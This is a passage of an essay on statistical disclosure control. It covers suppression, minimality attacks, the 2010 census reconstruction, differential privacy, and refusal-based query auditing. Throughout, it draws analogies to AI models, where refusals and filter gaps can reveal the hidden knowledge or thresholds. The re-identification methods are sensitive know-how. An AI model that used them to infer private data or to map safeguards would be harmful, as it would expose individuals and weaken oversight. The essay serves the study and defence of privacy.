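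One additional blank protects residents here, because a reader can no longer be sure of anyone's complete record. The protection is limited, though, because both sets include a white woman of 24, a man of 30 and a woman of 36, so a reader can still be certain of those details.

The extra blank could also mislead a reader who took the rule of three to mean that every blank hides a count below three. The true block has three Black females and the other possibility has two, so this reader would rule out the true set and settle on the false one. Complementary blanks therefore remove a figure that an outsider could use and also make the reason for any particular blank uncertain.

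How much another blank protects residents depends on what else is in the table. If the agency keeps the row for Black females but drops any one of the rows for females, males, Black residents or white residents, only one set of residents still fits the table, because the other rows supply the same information. Dropping the rows for both females and males leaves eight possible sets, but the three Black females and the 84-year-old man, who make up four of the seven residents, are the same in all eight.

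Recovery is this complete because the published figures tightly constrain the missing ones. Each total, mean or median is an equation that the missing figures must satisfy, and every added equation removes possibilities. A language model's answers contain no row totals. If a model can describe everything around a missing fact, those descriptions might narrow down what the fact could be, but they rarely fix it the way 36 − 14 − 9 − 11 fixes a count. The fourth premise is therefore much easier to satisfy with a statistical table than with a model. However, the clue that comes from the rule for hiding things does not depend on totals.

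### Hiding as little as possible

Agencies want to publish as much as they can, so they try to hide only what their rules require. How much they hide is therefore informative. The clearest example comes from business tables.

For these tables many agencies use the p-percent rule, which is meant to stop one firm from estimating a rival's figure to within p percent. Let T be the total sales in a cell, x₁ the largest firm's sales and x₂ the second largest firm's. The cell is sensitive if:

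T − x₁ − x₂ < (p / 100) × x₁

The left side is the combined sales of all the smaller firms. The second largest firm can subtract its own sales from the total, which leaves the largest firm's sales plus those of the smaller firms. Suppose T is 100, the two largest firms sell 70 and 25, and the rest sell 5. The rule assumes that the second firm already has a rough idea of what the smaller firms sell, so its estimate of the 70 would be wrong by at most 5, or about 7 percent. If p is 20, that is too close, and the agency blanks the total.

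The agency then adds complementary blanks until nobody can estimate the total to within 20 percent. *Methods for Tabular Data* describes how a reader may still work out the exact figure. Suppose the reader calculates in the usual way that the blank lies between 80 and 120. A reader who also knows that p is 20 can infer that the lower limit is at least 20 percent below the true total, so the total is at least 100. The upper limit must be at least 20 percent above the total, so the total is also at most 100, and therefore exactly 100.

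The trick reveals the exact total only because the agency gave the number the least protection that its rule allowed. If the range had run from 60 to 150, the same reasoning would have shown only that the total was between 75 and 125. The chapter advises that agencies may publish which rule they use but should keep the value of p secret. AI companies that name the subjects they block but don't publish their filters' thresholds follow a similar practice, whatever their reasons.

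The same kind of inference can expose individuals. *Minimality Attack in Privacy Preserving Data Publishing* (Wong, Fu and colleagues, 2007) studied the release of records about individuals, such as hospital patients. The publisher first removes names and blurs details such as birth dates, so that outsiders can't tell which record belongs to whom. One common rule limits what fraction of people in a group with identical details may share a sensitive diagnosis, and in the paper's example the limit is half.

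Suppose seven patients have the same sex and postcode. Andre and Kim were born in November 1930 and have HIV, while the other five were born in December 1930 and don't. The November group breaks the rule because everyone in it has HIV, so the publisher merges the two groups into one labelled "November or December 1930". Two of the seven people in the merged group have HIV, which is well under half, so the chance that Andre is one of them appears to be about 29%.

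An outsider with a list of everyone's birth dates, such as an electoral register, can learn more by asking why the publisher merged the groups. The December group has five people, so even two cases of HIV would have kept it within the limit. The November group must therefore have exceeded it. One case among its two people would have been exactly half, which the rule allows, so both must have HIV. Knowing that the publisher blurred the dates has taken the outsider from 29% to certainty.

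An outsider can usually infer only a probability. In another of their examples, three groups of two, two and ten people are merged, and five of the fourteen have HIV. An outsider can rule out every arrangement of the five cases in which no merging would have been necessary. Among the 430 arrangements that remain, the chance that a given person in the first group has HIV is about 62%, which is above the 50% limit the publisher was trying to enforce. The rate for the merged group is 36%.

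The attack also requires the outsider to know the identifying details of everyone in the original data, the privacy rule, how the publisher can blur those details, and that the publisher doesn't blur more than necessary. Wong and colleagues proved that the attack is possible only if this knowledge lets the outsider rule out some arrangement of the sensitive cases. Even then it can fail. For example, if the publisher merges a group of four people with a group of two, and three of the six are sensitive cases, the outsider can rule out one arrangement but still gives each person a 50% chance of being one of the three.

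Wong and colleagues then tested the attack on 45,222 records from a public dataset about American adults, treating a low level of education as the sensitive fact. They used an existing program to anonymize the data under the 50% limit. The attack broke the limit for some people, with an average confidence of about 90% for those people. To prevent this, they proposed deciding how to blur the identifying details without looking at the sensitive facts, then altering some of those facts where a group still broke the rule. An outsider could then no longer infer a secret from the decision to merge two groups.

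Later work suggests that the danger is smaller than these examples imply. Cormode, Li and colleagues (2010) found in *Minimizing minimality and maximizing utility* that the attack doesn't affect a large class of anonymization methods. Even against a method chosen for its weakness, the attack raised an outsider's confidence by at most a small constant factor, and in their experiments confidence about any one person stayed low. These results are compatible with the earlier ones because an outsider learns more when the decision to hide something depends more closely on the secret itself. A careful choice of method can weaken that connection without making the data useless.

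An AI developer who tries to remove hazardous knowledge while losing as little else as possible also makes a gap in the model stronger evidence that the missing knowledge was considered hazardous. Removal is still too imprecise for an outsider to draw conclusions from a gap in a model with as much certainty as from a merged group in a table, but the inference would become stronger as filters became more accurate.

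Cohen (2022) showed in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* that hiding as little as possible can be a problem even when the publisher treats every detail as potentially identifying. The privacy rule is k-anonymity, which requires each published record to match at least k − 1 others. In a small example with k = 2, the records list only whether each of four people is old and whether each is rich. The publisher pairs the records and replaces details with stars until the two in each pair match.

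A star under "old" hides a yes or no for each person, but it still shows that one person in the pair is old and the other is not. If both were old, the publisher could have printed "old" for both and they would still have matched. In one of Cohen's versions of the table, six of the eight details are stars, and this reasoning recovers everything except whether the old person in the first pair is also the rich one.

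Cohen proved that the problem extends beyond toy examples. For any k, there are kinds of data that make every method vulnerable if it hides as little as possible and blurs details in fixed steps, such as from city to country. With one fairly natural kind of data, an attacker could almost always narrow at least three-eighths of the details in a substantial share of the records. With a more contrived kind, the attacker could recover every detail of every record with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

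These theorems show that such data exist, but not that most real datasets are like them. The attacker also has to know the general statistical pattern of the data, and the dataset needs many attributes relative to the number of people in it. Cohen did not test the attack on anonymization software, and as far as he knows, none of the free packages guarantees that it hides as little as possible. A program that sometimes hides more than it needs to loses useful data, but it also makes an outsider less sure what each star means.

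## Rebuilding census records from published totals

The block-by-block tables from the 2010 US census had no blank cells. The Census Bureau swapped some households and then published its counts in full, assuming that adding people together was enough to hide each of them. Bureau researchers later reconstructed individual records from a fraction of those counts, and tens of millions of these records matched the Bureau's confidential file. In the terms used for AI models, this was content leakage without target leakage, because the records could be reconstructed from the published figures even though no gap in the tables pointed to them.

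### Too many accurate answers

In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that a database must leak in this way under certain conditions. Their paper, *Revealing information while preserving privacy*, treats a database as a secret list of zeros and ones, with one digit for each of n people. A one might mean that the person has a particular disease. An outsider can name any group of people and ask how many ones the group has, and the owner gives an answer that may be wrong by up to E.

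Suppose the outsider asks about every possible group, then writes down any list of zeros and ones that fits all the answers to within E. That list will be wrong about at most 4E people, for the following reasons:

1. Take the people who have a one in the true list and a zero in the outsider's. If there are k of them, the true count for this group is k and the outsider's count is 0.
2. Both counts are within E of the owner's answer, so they are at most 2E apart, and k is at most 2E.
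3. The same reasoning applies to the people who have a zero in the true list and a one in the outsider's, so there are at most 2E of them too.
4. Every mistake falls into one of these two groups, so the outsider makes at most 4E mistakes.

With 1,000 people and answers that are off by up to 10, the outsider is right about at least 960 of them. Hiding most of the database would require errors equal to a sizeable fraction of the number of people, which would make the answers nearly useless.

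Nobody could ask about every group, since 1,000 people can form about 10³⁰¹ groups. Dinur and Nissim's other main result requires far fewer questions. If the errors are much smaller than the square root of n, a computer can recover almost the whole list in a reasonable time from the answers to roughly n × (log n)² questions about randomly chosen groups. In a database of a million people, the square root of n is 1,000, so errors of two or three people would offer little protection against someone who could ask enough questions.

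Too many answers that are too accurate determine the contents of a database. The owner can prevent this by answering fewer questions or by adding larger errors to the answers. The theorem didn't settle whether the 2010 census was vulnerable, because the Bureau chose which tables to publish and outsiders could not choose which groups to ask about.

### Limiting what one record can change

Random noise can supply the errors, but the owner still has to decide how much to add. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Nissim and two colleagues defined in 2006, gives a way to decide. It compares a database D with a database D′ that differs from it in one person's record. A publishing method M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

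P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ exchanged. If ε is close to zero, e^ε is close to 1, so the method is almost equally likely to produce any given result with or without the person's record. A reader of the result can then learn very little that depends on that record.

Suppose ε is 0.5, so e^ε is about 1.65. A reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that a neighbour is included in a count can become at most 62% sure after seeing the published figure. One standard method adds a random number to the count, with an average size of 1/ε, or two people here. An error of that size would ruin a count of the two people who fish in a small district, but it would hardly matter in a count of a county's 50,000 farmers.

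Each further publication adds to the total ε. Ten counts, each with an ε of 0.5, have a combined ε of 5, which could raise the same reader's confidence from 50% to more than 99%. To publish all ten and keep the total at 0.5, the owner would have to give each count an ε of 0.05 and accept an average error of 20 people. This is consistent with Dinur and Nissim's result, because an owner who answers more questions has to answer each one less accurately.

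The 2020 census used a variant of differential privacy. According to Bailie, Gong and Meng (2025), in *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken*, the Census Bureau first added noise to all the data, then removed it from the figures it had to publish exactly, such as each state's population. The privacy guarantee therefore covers only what a reader can't already learn from the exact figures.

### Rebuilding the 2010 records

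Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023; final version 2025), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tested whether the older tables were vulnerable. The Bureau had published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census in 180 sets of tables. The researchers used 34 of these sets to try to recover each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (Hispanic or not) as recorded in the file the Bureau had used to make the tables.

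The Bureau still treated that file as confidential, even though it already included the swapped households. It released only a 10% sample of the individual records to the public and named no area with fewer than 100,000 residents. The tables had no such limits and covered every block, even those with a single resident.

A block in Yankton, South Dakota, had one resident in 2010. One table shows that this person was white, another that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he was not Hispanic. None of the tables the researchers needed listed all these facts together, but they must all describe the same man because the block had only one resident. For larger blocks the researchers used a solver, as in the seven-person example.

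More than one set of records may fit the same tables, so the researchers also calculated a limit on how much two fitting sets could differ, which they call "solution variability". If it is 5% for a block, no two fitting sets differ in more than 5% of their records. If it is zero, only one set fits, and the outsider knows it matches the Bureau's file.

Solution variability was zero in 70% of inhabited blocks. These blocks averaged about 22 people, compared with about 114 in the rest, so they had 97 million residents, just under a third of the population. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of the rebuilt records could differ from the Bureau's file. They could differ only in race or ethnicity, because two of the tables gave the exact number of males and females in each age group on every block.

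Anyone can calculate solution variability from the published tables alone, so an outsider can tell which blocks have only one solution. This makes the 97 million records more useful to an outsider than an equally accurate set of guesses, because someone whose guesses are right 90% of the time usually doesn't know which ones are wrong.

These results depend on a fairly generous definition of "match". The researchers sorted ages into 38 groups, with single years up to 21, then mostly bands of two to five years, and a last group for everyone aged 85 or over. They also compared their rebuilt records with the census responses as they were before any swapping. With grouped ages, 91.9% of the records agreed on every detail, but only 46.6% did with exact ages. In blocks with fewer than ten people, where the Bureau had concentrated its swapping, 74% agreed with grouped ages.

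Publishing slightly less would not have helped much. An earlier version of the experiment left out two of the 34 sets of tables, both about race. The solution was still unique in 65% of blocks, which determined the records of 82.9 million people. Including the two sets would have determined the records of another 14.3 million. Withholding them protected only about one in seven of the people whose records the full collection exposed, because the other tables overlapped heavily with them.

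Some census data users had apparently worked out the basic idea without a theorem. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2023) quotes a state demographer who told a meeting that it was possible to turn the tables from past censuses into something like a file of individual records, but that doing so was "a pain in the neck."

### Putting names to the records

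A rebuilt record has no name. To identify the person, an outsider needs a list of names with addresses, sexes and birth dates. Abowd and colleagues tried two such lists. The first combined data that the Bureau had bought from four companies around 2010. Only 37% of its usable entries agreed with a census record on the person, block, sex and age group. The second came from the census responses, to represent an outsider with nearly perfect information. Neither list included race or ethnicity, which the outsider had to take from the rebuilt records.

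With the accurate list, the outsider made 268 million inferences about race and ethnicity, and 77.9% were right. But guessing the most common race and ethnicity on each block would have been right 76.6% of the time. With the commercial list, this simple guess did better than reconstruction, at 45.9% against 41.2%. The overall success rate is therefore poor evidence that reconstruction exposed anyone.

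The simple guess fails for people who differ from their neighbours, so the researchers separately examined 3.4 million people who lived on a block with only one solution, were the only person of their sex and age group there, and did not have the block's most common race and ethnicity. With the accurate list, the outsider could link 2.4 million of them to a rebuilt record and was right about the race and ethnicity of 95% of those. The simple guess was right for 2.5%, and guessing at random in proportion to the block's population was right for about 20%.

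The commercial list correctly located far fewer people who stood out on their blocks, 908,000 in all. The outsider could link 587,000 of them to a rebuilt record, again with about 95% accuracy. So an outsider using data that anyone could buy in 2010 would have learned the race and ethnicity of about 560,000 of these people. They are a small share of the 309 million people in the census, but they belong to the group that swapping was most meant to protect.

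Swapping did protect some of them. Even an outsider with the accurate list would find no matching record for nearly a million of the 3.4 million, mostly because the Bureau had moved their households' records to other blocks.

### What the critics dispute

Demographers and privacy researchers raised several objections to the first results, which the Bureau announced in 2019. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper argued that chance could account for most of the matches. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identificationAttack* (Francis, 2022) describes their test. They built 10,000 imaginary blocks by drawing ages and sexes at random in the national proportions, then "reconstructed" the blocks by drawing again. They assumed that race and ethnicity would be right 78% of the time, because 78% of people have the most common combination on their block. About 41% of the random records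 matched on every detail, compared with 45% in the Bureau's experiment.

Abowd and colleagues reply that this simulation counted matches too generously. It let one common type of record match several people, whereas they removed each record after its first match. But their own tests confirm that the national rates were close to what simple guessing would achieve. Chance explains the results much less well in blocks that have only one solution, since no other set of records fits the tables. The objection still applies mostly to exact ages, where fewer than half of the rebuilt records were right.

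Krishnamurty Muralidhar, writing alone and then with Josep Domingo-Ferrer, objected that many sets of records can fit the same tables, so choosing any one set is arbitrary. The Bureau replied that the number of solutions matters less than how much they differ. A block could have thousands of solutions that differ in only one resident's record. The limit of 20.1% shows that most of the rebuilt records are the same in every solution, at least when ages are grouped.

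*Escalation of Commitment* (2024), a later paper by critics, suggests that the Bureau turned to grouped ages because single years are so hard to reconstruct. This is a fair reading of the results for adults. But an outsider who already has a list of birth dates doesn't need exact ages, only enough detail to tell a block's residents apart. Abowd and colleagues found that 44% of people were the only person of their sex and age on their block, so the grouped ages still left many people exposed.

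Francis took a version of the 2010 data that the Bureau had protected with noise and guessed that everyone had the most common race and ethnicity on their block. Using only an address, he was right about 75% of the time for 98% of the population, and almost always right for 11%. The Bureau's reconstruction had also been right about 75% of the time, but for 85% of the population, and it needed each person's age and sex as well. Francis argued that either the noise had failed or inferring someone's race in this way was not a breach of privacy. He thought it was not a breach, in which case the Bureau had not shown that it needed the noise. Christopher Kenny and colleagues had got a similar result in 2021 by also using people's names, and noise did not make their predictions worse.

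In reply, Abowd and colleagues distinguish between what readers learn about a community and what they learn because a particular person answered the census. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents identified as white in 2020. Anyone can infer from this that a given resident is probably white, and the inference would be just as good if that resident had never filled in the form. A census is supposed to make such inferences possible. But if a resident is the only Asian woman in her age group on the block, readers can learn her race from the tables only because she is in them.

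Francis had asked for cases in which the attack revealed much more than the statistics were meant to, and the results for the 3.4 million people qualify. They don't show whether the harm was large enough to justify adding the noise. The experiment covered only race and ethnicity, which neighbours often know already. Abowd and colleagues point out that census tables also contain facts many people would rather keep private, such as whether a child is adopted or a couple is same-sex, but they didn't try to recover these.

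Jarmin and colleagues add that critics often compare differential privacy with unrestricted access to the data, which no method of protection can match. Some economists had complained that the new system would prevent researchers from calculating an unlimited number of accurate statistics. Dinur and Nissim's result implies that any method that allowed such calculations would also allow someone to reconstruct the database. This is a good answer to the economists' complaint, but it doesn't address the objection that the Bureau added more noise than it needed.

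### Choosing a method for 2020

The Bureau compared the alternatives by applying each one to the 2010 data and checking what an outsider could recover. For suppression, Abowd and colleagues adapted the rules from the 1980 census and tried them on the four tables that states use to redraw voting districts. The rules would have blanked up to 83.8% of the cells and withheld up to 87.7% of the block-level tables. States draw new districts out of blocks after the Bureau publishes the data, so the missing blocks would have made the tables useless for redistricting. The suppressed data still wouldn't have been secure, because the 1980 rules didn't include complementary suppression, which hides additional cells so that the blanked ones can't be calculated from the totals. Adding it would have removed even more data.

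Swapping more households was another option. A low rate protects few people. Jarmin and colleagues note that if an agency swaps one record in ten, an outsider can be at least 90% confident that any given record is genuine. The Bureau tried rates of 5% and 50% and compared them with the noise-based system it had designed for 2020. The table shows what an outsider with the accurate list of names could do in each case.

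| Protection applied to the 2010 data | Rebuilt records that match the original responses | People linked, out of the 3.4 million who stood out | Correct inferences about those linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping as used in 2010 | 91.9% | 2.4 million | 95.2% |
| 5% of households swapped | 91.1% | 3.2 million | 97.4% |
| 50% of households swapped | 62.6% | 2.0 million | 77.9% |
| Noise, as used in 2020 | 36.6% | 0.7 million | 21.8% |

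With noise, the outsider did about as well as someone guessing at random in proportion to the block's population. With half of all households swapped, the outsider was still right more than three times in four. The 5% test makes light swapping look worse than it has to be, because the Bureau had concentrated on small blocks in 2010 and the test did not. This is how 5% swapping could protect people less well than the system it was supposed to improve on.

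The choice also depended on accuracy. Swapping 5% of households gave figures about as accurate as those published in 2010, while swapping 50% made most statistics far less accurate than noise did. Noise also reduced accuracy. Francis looked mainly at how many adults on each block had the most common race and ethnicity, and found that the noisy figure was usually within ten people of the 2010 figure. The typical error was about three people on the smallest blocks and four on the largest. An error of three is trivial on a block of 800 people but badly distorts the figures for a block of eight.

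Kenny and colleagues warned that errors like these could affect redistricting, although they tested a version with more noise than the Bureau's final one. In reply, Abowd and colleagues cite two other studies. Bureau statisticians found the 2020 data fit for drawing districts, and outside researchers found that adding noise worked about as well as swapping for this purpose and protected people's privacy better. These findings don't help researchers who study very small places, and Francis lists several studies that found problems for work on health and population.

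The comparison comes from people who worked for the Bureau, some of whom had helped design the winning system, though they published their code and results for others to check. It also measures protection against only one kind of attack. Bailie and colleagues proved that a form of swapping much like the one used in 2010 also satisfies differential privacy, if one sets aside the totals it leaves exact. The 2020 system requires the same exception, but swapping leaves many more totals exact. They calculated that swapping in 2020 could have had a smaller ε than the system actually used, which would have looked like stronger protection to anyone who ignored how much swapping published without noise.

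### The ban on noise

Adding noise had performed best in this comparison, but in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) barred the Census Bureau from using it in any statistical product. The Bureau should instead prefer coarsening, which means publishing less detail, for example by rounding figures or grouping ages. It may suppress figures only as a last resort. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban also covers swapping and artificial records, so the Bureau can't go back to its 2010 methods either. The 2020 results stay as published.

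The Bureau says the order responds to concerns that noise had made its statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026) argues that the order returns the Bureau to techniques from the early 1970s and will lead to less useful statistics, weaker privacy protection or both. *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* (Desfontaines) objects that removing a tool doesn't remove the trade-off between detail and privacy. Dwork has a stake in the dispute as an inventor of differential privacy, but the Bureau itself acknowledges that the permitted methods can reduce how much data it publishes and how detailed the data are, especially for small areas and small groups.

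It is still unclear how much detail the 2030 census will lose. Wang (2026) reported in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* that states might get less public data for redistricting. Hart (2026) reported in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that the Bureau's leaders said at a conference in August that they were not discontinuing any data products. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reported that officials also conceded that the order limits what they can publish. The Bureau plans to release a trial set of tables in mid-2027 and ask the public for comments.

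In the 2010 experiment, the block tables already grouped most adult ages into bands, which is a form of coarsening, but the researchers could still determine the records of 97 million people. Coarsening can work if it goes far enough, because an outsider learns less from fewer and vaguer figures. But the Bureau would probably have to publish much less about individual blocks than it did in 2010.

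### What made reconstruction possible

Reconstruction worked on the 2010 tables because they contained many exact figures, described people by a fixed list of attributes, and gave totals that had to add up. If any one of these had been missing, an outsider would have recovered much less. Knowledge in an AI model may or may not meet the same conditions.

The 34 sets of tables contained about 5 billion independent statistics for inhabited areas, or 16 for every person counted. That still seemed too few to rebuild the records. In *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, Abowd and Schmutte (2018) counted about 500,000 possible combinations of a person's characteristics on each of roughly 10 million blocks. That makes 5 trillion unknown numbers, hundreds of times the number of independent statistics in all the main 2010 publications.

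The zeros in the tables supply the missing information. One Alabama block in the experiment had 16 residents. The tables show that four were white, twelve were Black, nobody was of any other race, and nobody was Hispanic. The 63 racial categories and two ethnic ones make 126 possible combinations, and these figures rule out all but two. Other tables give the sexes and age groups of the white and Black residents separately, which determines the remaining details. The Bureau's older methods did not disguise zeros, so a nearly empty table could rule out more possibilities than a full one.

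A solver can go through the possibilities only because the list of attributes is fixed. The list has two sexes, 38 age groups and 126 combinations of race and ethnicity, so every resident of a block must be one of 9,576 kinds of person. An outsider knows this list in advance because the Bureau publishes it. If people had described themselves in their own words, the outsider would have no complete list of possible answers, and a count of zero in one category would rule out very little.

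The totals had to add up because the Bureau calculated every table from the same file. An outsider can therefore combine a table about race with a table about age, knowing that both describe the same people. But consistent tables aren't enough to recover the original responses, as the 2020 system shows. That system adds noise and then adjusts the figures to make them consistent, so a solver can still work back from the tables to individual records. When Abowd and colleagues did this, 36.6% of the rebuilt records matched the original responses, compared with 36.7% for the noisy file behind the tables. The reconstruction had apparently recovered the noisy records almost perfectly, rather than the original ones.

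## Refusals that reveal the answer

Reconstruction requires enough accurate answers, so a database owner might try to prevent it by refusing the most revealing questions. In query auditing, a program refuses a question if the answer, combined with earlier answers, would expose someone's private figure. Otherwise it answers truthfully. A refusal can still reveal a figure, even though the answers alone do not.

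### The largest of three numbers

Suppose a database holds the profits of three firms, a, b and c. A user may ask for the largest profit in any group of firms but must not learn what any one firm made. The user asks for the largest profit among all three, and the answer is $9 million. This answer is safe because any of the three could have made that much.

The user then asks for the largest of a and b. If that is also 9, the program can answer, since the user won't know which of the two firms made it. If it is lower, say 7, the answer would show that c is 9, so the program refuses.

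The program refuses only in this case, so a user who knows how it decides can conclude from the refusal that c is 9. The refusal hides the 7 but reveals c, the figure it was supposed to protect.

Shmatikov's university lecture *Query Auditing* credits two similar examples to Kobbi Nissim. In one, a user learns that three numbers add up to 15 and then asks for the largest, but the program refuses to answer. If the largest were 6, the program would have no reason to refuse, because the user couldn't tell which number it was. The answer would expose the numbers only if the largest were 5, because all three would then have to be 5. The user can therefore work out the whole database from the refusal.

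The other example has three numbers between 0 and 100, and the program must not let anyone narrow any of them to a range of one unit. The user asks for the sum of the first two, and the program refuses. The sum must therefore be at most 1 or at least 199, so both numbers are between 0 and 1 or both are between 99 and 100. The user then asks for the sum of the second and third and gets 50. That answer would be harmless by itself, but after the refusal it shows that the first two numbers are between 0 and 1 and the third is between 49 and 50, which breaks the rule for all three.

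Programs like these go wrong because they use a test designed for auditing questions that have already been answered. An auditor only has to check what the answers reveal together. When a program uses the same test to decide which questions to answer, its decisions also reveal information, which the test doesn't account for.

### A refusal the asker could have predicted

*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005; journal version *Denials leak information*, 2013) proposed a way to stop refusals from leaking information. A refusal is simulatable if the program decides on it using only the earlier questions, its answers to them and the new question, without looking at data the user hasn't seen. The user has the same information, so they could run the same procedure, predict every refusal and learn nothing new from being refused.

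In the example of the three firms, the program uses only the earlier answer, that the largest profit is 9, to decide whether to answer the next question. It checks whether the next answer would expose a firm under any set of profits that fits the earlier one. If a, b and c had made 7, 4 and 9, giving the largest of a and b would reveal that c made the 9. The program therefore refuses, and it would also have refused if a had made the 9, so the user learns nothing about c from the refusal. The program can still answer a question about three other firms, because no possible answer would expose any of them.

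However, the simulatable program refuses many harmless questions. If each of the three firms is equally likely to have the largest profit, c has it one time in three, and the original program would refuse only then. The simulatable program refuses every time, so two out of three of its refusals withhold an answer that would have done no harm.

With yes-or-no facts, a simulatable program may have to refuse many more questions. Suppose a user asks how many people in a group have a certain disease. If the answer equals the size of the group, it shows that everyone in it is ill. This could happen with any group, so a simulatable program that tolerates no risk has to refuse even the first question. Shmatikov points out that this is a reason to let the program look at the actual data, but then its refusals can again reveal the answer.

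Kenthapadi and colleagues proposed a looser standard, which lets the program answer as long as the user's estimate of the probability that a private value lies in any small range doesn't change much. The program can then accept very unlikely risks, such as the risk that everybody in a large group turns out to be ill. It still decides without looking at the hidden data, so its refusals remain predictable.

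A program that audits questions also has to track who is asking and what they have already learned. *The future of statistical disclosure control* (Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer, 2018) names collusion between users and the work of tracking past questions as two of the main problems with refusing. For example, one user could ask for the largest profit of the three firms while another asks for the largest of a and b. If the program audits the two users separately, it answers both, and they can work out c together.

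Another approach is to limit how much all the replies together could reveal, whatever the user asks. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI auditor that inspects private data for an outsider and may reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A malicious outsider could still extract a secret piece by piece with enough true-or-false questions, so the system limits the number of questions in a session:

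maximum leakage in bits = number of questions × log₂(number of possible replies)

An outsider who asks about 40 questions, each with four possible replies, can learn at most about 80 bits, enough for ten characters of ordinary text. The formula counts "unsure" and "error" as replies, so the limit holds even if the outsider can interpret them perfectly. But 80 bits could be a serious leak if the secret is a short password, and the limit applies to only one session.

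### Refusing and lying

Database researchers had studied revealing refusals long before 2005. In *Answering Queries Without Revealing Secrets* (1983), Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet compared several rules for deciding when to refuse. They proved that one rule was safe even if the asker knew which information was secret. Some of the others were safe only if the asker didn't know this.

Later researchers also considered systems that lie. Biskup and Bonatti's *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation* covers refusing, lying and combinations of the two in one framework. It allows for askers who know the policy (the list of things the system protects) and askers who don't. It also allows for different kinds of secret. Sometimes the asker must not learn whether a statement is true or false. More often, the asker must not learn that it is true but may learn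 that it is false.

Biskup and Weibert, in *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, use the example of a database about job applicants. An employer must not learn that an applicant has cancer, because it might cost them the job, but may learn that an applicant does not have it. The database may also have no information either way. Biskup and Weibert (2005), in *Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases*, set out what different systems would reply when the employer asks directly whether an applicant has cancer:

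| What the database contains | Refusing only to hide a "yes" | Safe refusing | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Refuses | Refuses | "Don't know" |
| No | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| No information | "Don't know" | Refuses | "Don't know" |

The system in the second column refuses only when the applicant has cancer, so its refusal reveals the diagnosis. The safe system also refuses when it has no information, so an employer who gets a refusal can't be certain that the applicant has cancer. The lying system replies "don't know" in exactly the cases where the safe one refuses. An employer who knows both rules therefore learns the same from either, and lying hides more only from people who believe the reply.

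The safe system guarantees only that the employer can't be certain. Suppose the database lists 20 of 1,000 applicants as having cancer and 970 as not having it, and has no information on the other 10. The system refuses to answer for the 20 and the 10, so a refusal raises the chance that an applicant is listed as having cancer from 2% to 67% (20 of 30). This satisfies the definition of confidentiality but would do little to reassure the applicant. To keep the chance at 2%, the system would have to refuse to answer for all 1,000.

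To protect secrets, the system must also refuse some questions about other things. In a version of Biskup and Weibert's medical example, the employer knows that anyone listed as ill has AIDS, cancer or influenza. The first two are secret. The system confirms that an applicant is ill and answers that they don't have AIDS. If it then ruled out influenza, the employer would know that the applicant has cancer. The system must therefore refuse the question about influenza when the answer is "no", and it must refuse in at least one other case to disguise this. Under the 2005 paper's rule, it also refuses when it has no information about influenza, even though "don't know" would be true and harmless.

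In other cases, the answer "don't know" reveals information. If clinic staff leave a field blank only for patients they have sent to a cancer ward, an employer who knows this can learn a diagnosis from the blank. Biskup and Weibert conclude that a system can't always answer "don't know" when it lacks information. Their 2004 design needed three kinds of extra refusal, and they proved that no safe design of the same type could use fewer. Researchers are still working on ways for such systems to disclose more, as in *Enhancing cooperativity in controlled query evaluation over ontologies* (Bonatti, Cima and colleagues, 2025).

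If a system lies, the user may not notice that anything is missing. But the system has to keep its lies consistent, and it can reach a question that it has no safe way to answer. Suppose a patient has cancer, and a system that can say only "yes" or "no" must keep both AIDS and cancer secret. A user asks whether the patient has at least one of the two, and the system truthfully says yes. The user then asks about cancer. "Yes" reveals the cancer, and "no" implies that the patient has AIDS, which would also appear to reveal a secret. Biskup and Weibert call a case in which every possible answer is harmful a "hopeless situation".

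To avoid it, the system would have had to lie in reply to the first question. A system that only lies must protect every either-or combination of its secrets, even those that would be harmless to confirm. A system that refuses can confirm that the patient has one of the two diseases and then refuse to say which. A combined system can lie when a safe lie is available and refuse otherwise.

The people harmed by the lies are often those who most need the truth. Biskup and Weibert mention doctors and nurses who rely on a database to choose the right medication. If the database refuses to answer, they know to look elsewhere, but if it lies, they may give the wrong drug. In a theoretical analysis, *For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying*, Biskup (2000) found that when askers don't know what is secret, a system that refuses can protect the same secrets as one that lies while giving more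 useful answers.

A system can refuse less often if the asker doesn't know its refusal policy. An employer who gets a refusal then can't tell whether the system is hiding a "yes" or a "no". But this protection disappears if someone learns or guesses the policy, just as a reader who knows the threshold for a census table can sometimes tell which blanks are extra.

Pappachan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Inferences through Data Dependencies on Sensitive Data*, hid people's home states in an artificial tax dataset, and ordinary data-cleaning software recovered all of them from the remaining entries. To prevent this, their method hides a small number of additional entries, but the researchers have to assume that users can't tell which entries are sensitive.

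These methods are designed to prevent content leakage. Refusals may still gradually reveal the policy, though only to an asker who doesn't already know it, and the methods aren't guaranteed to prevent this. Simulatable refusal has the same limitation. Users can predict refusals only if they know the rule behind them, so an AI developer who keeps the exact boundary of a forbidden subject secret can't ensure that refusals tell users nothing new.

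### Neither confirm nor deny

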